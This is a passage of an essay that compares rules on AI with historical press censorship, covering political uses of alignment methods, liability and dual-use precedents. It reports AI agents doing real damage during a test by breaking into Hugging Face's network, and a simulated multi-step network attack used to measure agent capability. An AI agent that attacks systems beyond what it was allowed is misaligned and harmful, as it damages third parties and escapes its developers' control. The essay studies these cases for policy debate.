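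Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that developers can use the same methods to suppress opinions. (This is Sarah Ball, a statistician in Munich, not the Dean Ball who argued for regulating companies.) The paper divides alignment methods, the techniques for making a model behave as its developer intends, into three stages. Developers can filter the training text, which is expensive but determines what the model knows. They can then train the model on examples of preferred answers, which costs less and lasts until someone retrains it. Finally, they can add hidden instructions or filters that apply while people use the model, which are cheap and take effect at once but leave the underlying model unchanged.

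Governments and companies already use these methods for political ends. China's internet regulator reportedly expects developers to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, apparently by changing its hidden instructions. Grok praised Hitler after one such change, an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

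Ball and Hackemann compare alignment with nuclear physics, which produced both power stations and bombs. Sixteenth-century expurgated books are a closer parallel, but each correction took time and a new printing. Readers could also sometimes compare an expurgated copy with an older one. A company can change its AI's hidden instructions for every user in minutes, and users have no earlier version to compare with the new one.

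Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor them. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models give more censored answers in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. In the same way, a censor's cuts to an old book could carry over into later editions.

### A machine that can act

Every illegal pamphlet had an author and a printer, even if officials never found them, but an AI agent can take a long series of steps that nobody chose one by one. AISI tests this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before it stalled. The test is easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no active defenders, whereas Hugging Face had them when OpenAI's agents broke in.

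That attack also weakens one of Howard's arguments. He wrote in 2023 that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model only calculates numbers until someone uses it. But these agents did their damage during a test. If a test counts as a use, a rule on use has to cover what happens inside a developer's laboratory before release, which is much of what supporters of rules on developers want.

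Penalties worked on printers because they could lose their income, their shops or their lives. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible for what it does. The law took a similar approach to print when it held the bookseller John Almon responsible for what his staff sold. Such liability gives an owner a reason to supervise. It works less well when the supervisor cannot predict what the agent will do, and hardly at all when an unknown person runs the agent on an open-weight model.

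### Different purposes, similar powers

Printing laws may be a poor guide to AI because most censors burned books to suppress opinions about God or the king. California's SB 53, by contrast, concerns mass casualties and damage of over $1 billion. Readers who disagree with a heretical book can publish a reply, which would be no defense against a pathogen. Testers can also check, at least in part, whether a model's technical instructions would work, but no experiment can establish that a book is heretical.

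The scale of harm that AI might enable is a strong objection to treating every AI rule as a new form of censorship. It also raises the standard that a control has to meet. The Crown could tolerate seven Marprelate tracts in a year, but one successful biological attack might kill thousands of people. A control that only makes an offence slower and riskier to commit is therefore much less reassuring for AI than it was for printing.

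The censors would not have drawn a sharp line between preventing error and preventing bloodshed, because they thought they were doing both. In 1662 a royal minister blamed the free press for a civil war. John Twyn was executed for printing a justification of rebellion. Methods of evasion also have little to do with the purpose of a ban, since prayer books and libels could be carried over the Jura by mule in the same way.

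For physical danger, Mark and Scher offer a closer precedent than print. Physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940, before the American government required any secrecy. One unpublished report found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons for graphite to work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. A history of classification quoted by Mark and Scher suggests that publishing the report might have changed the German programme significantly. This self-policing worked, but the physicists were few and shared a wartime enemy. AI developers are commercial rivals, and their staff take much of their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

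The main reply to the objection is that governments can use a power meant for one purpose to serve another. Officials who can make a model refuse questions about nerve gas can use the same procedure to make it refuse questions about a massacre. Likewise, the Stationers gained search powers in 1586 that they could also use against pirated schoolbooks.

Ball and Hackemann consider two answers to this concern. One is that governments can censor AI in other ways, as China has done by banning foreign models. They can, but a ban is obvious, while a trained refusal or a slanted answer may go unnoticed. The other is that courts in democracies would stop such abuse. Courts might stop a government, but Ball and Hackemann point out that the First Amendment may protect an American company that slants its own model.

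How much the reply matters depends on the power in question. A power to approve a model's answers gives officials a great deal of influence over what people read, even if the law at first mentions only weapons, while a duty to guard model weights against theft or to report a serious accident gives them little. The wording of the law also matters, because a rule limited to instructions for causing mass casualties would be much harder to use against a political opponent than the 1662 act's ban on "offensive" books.
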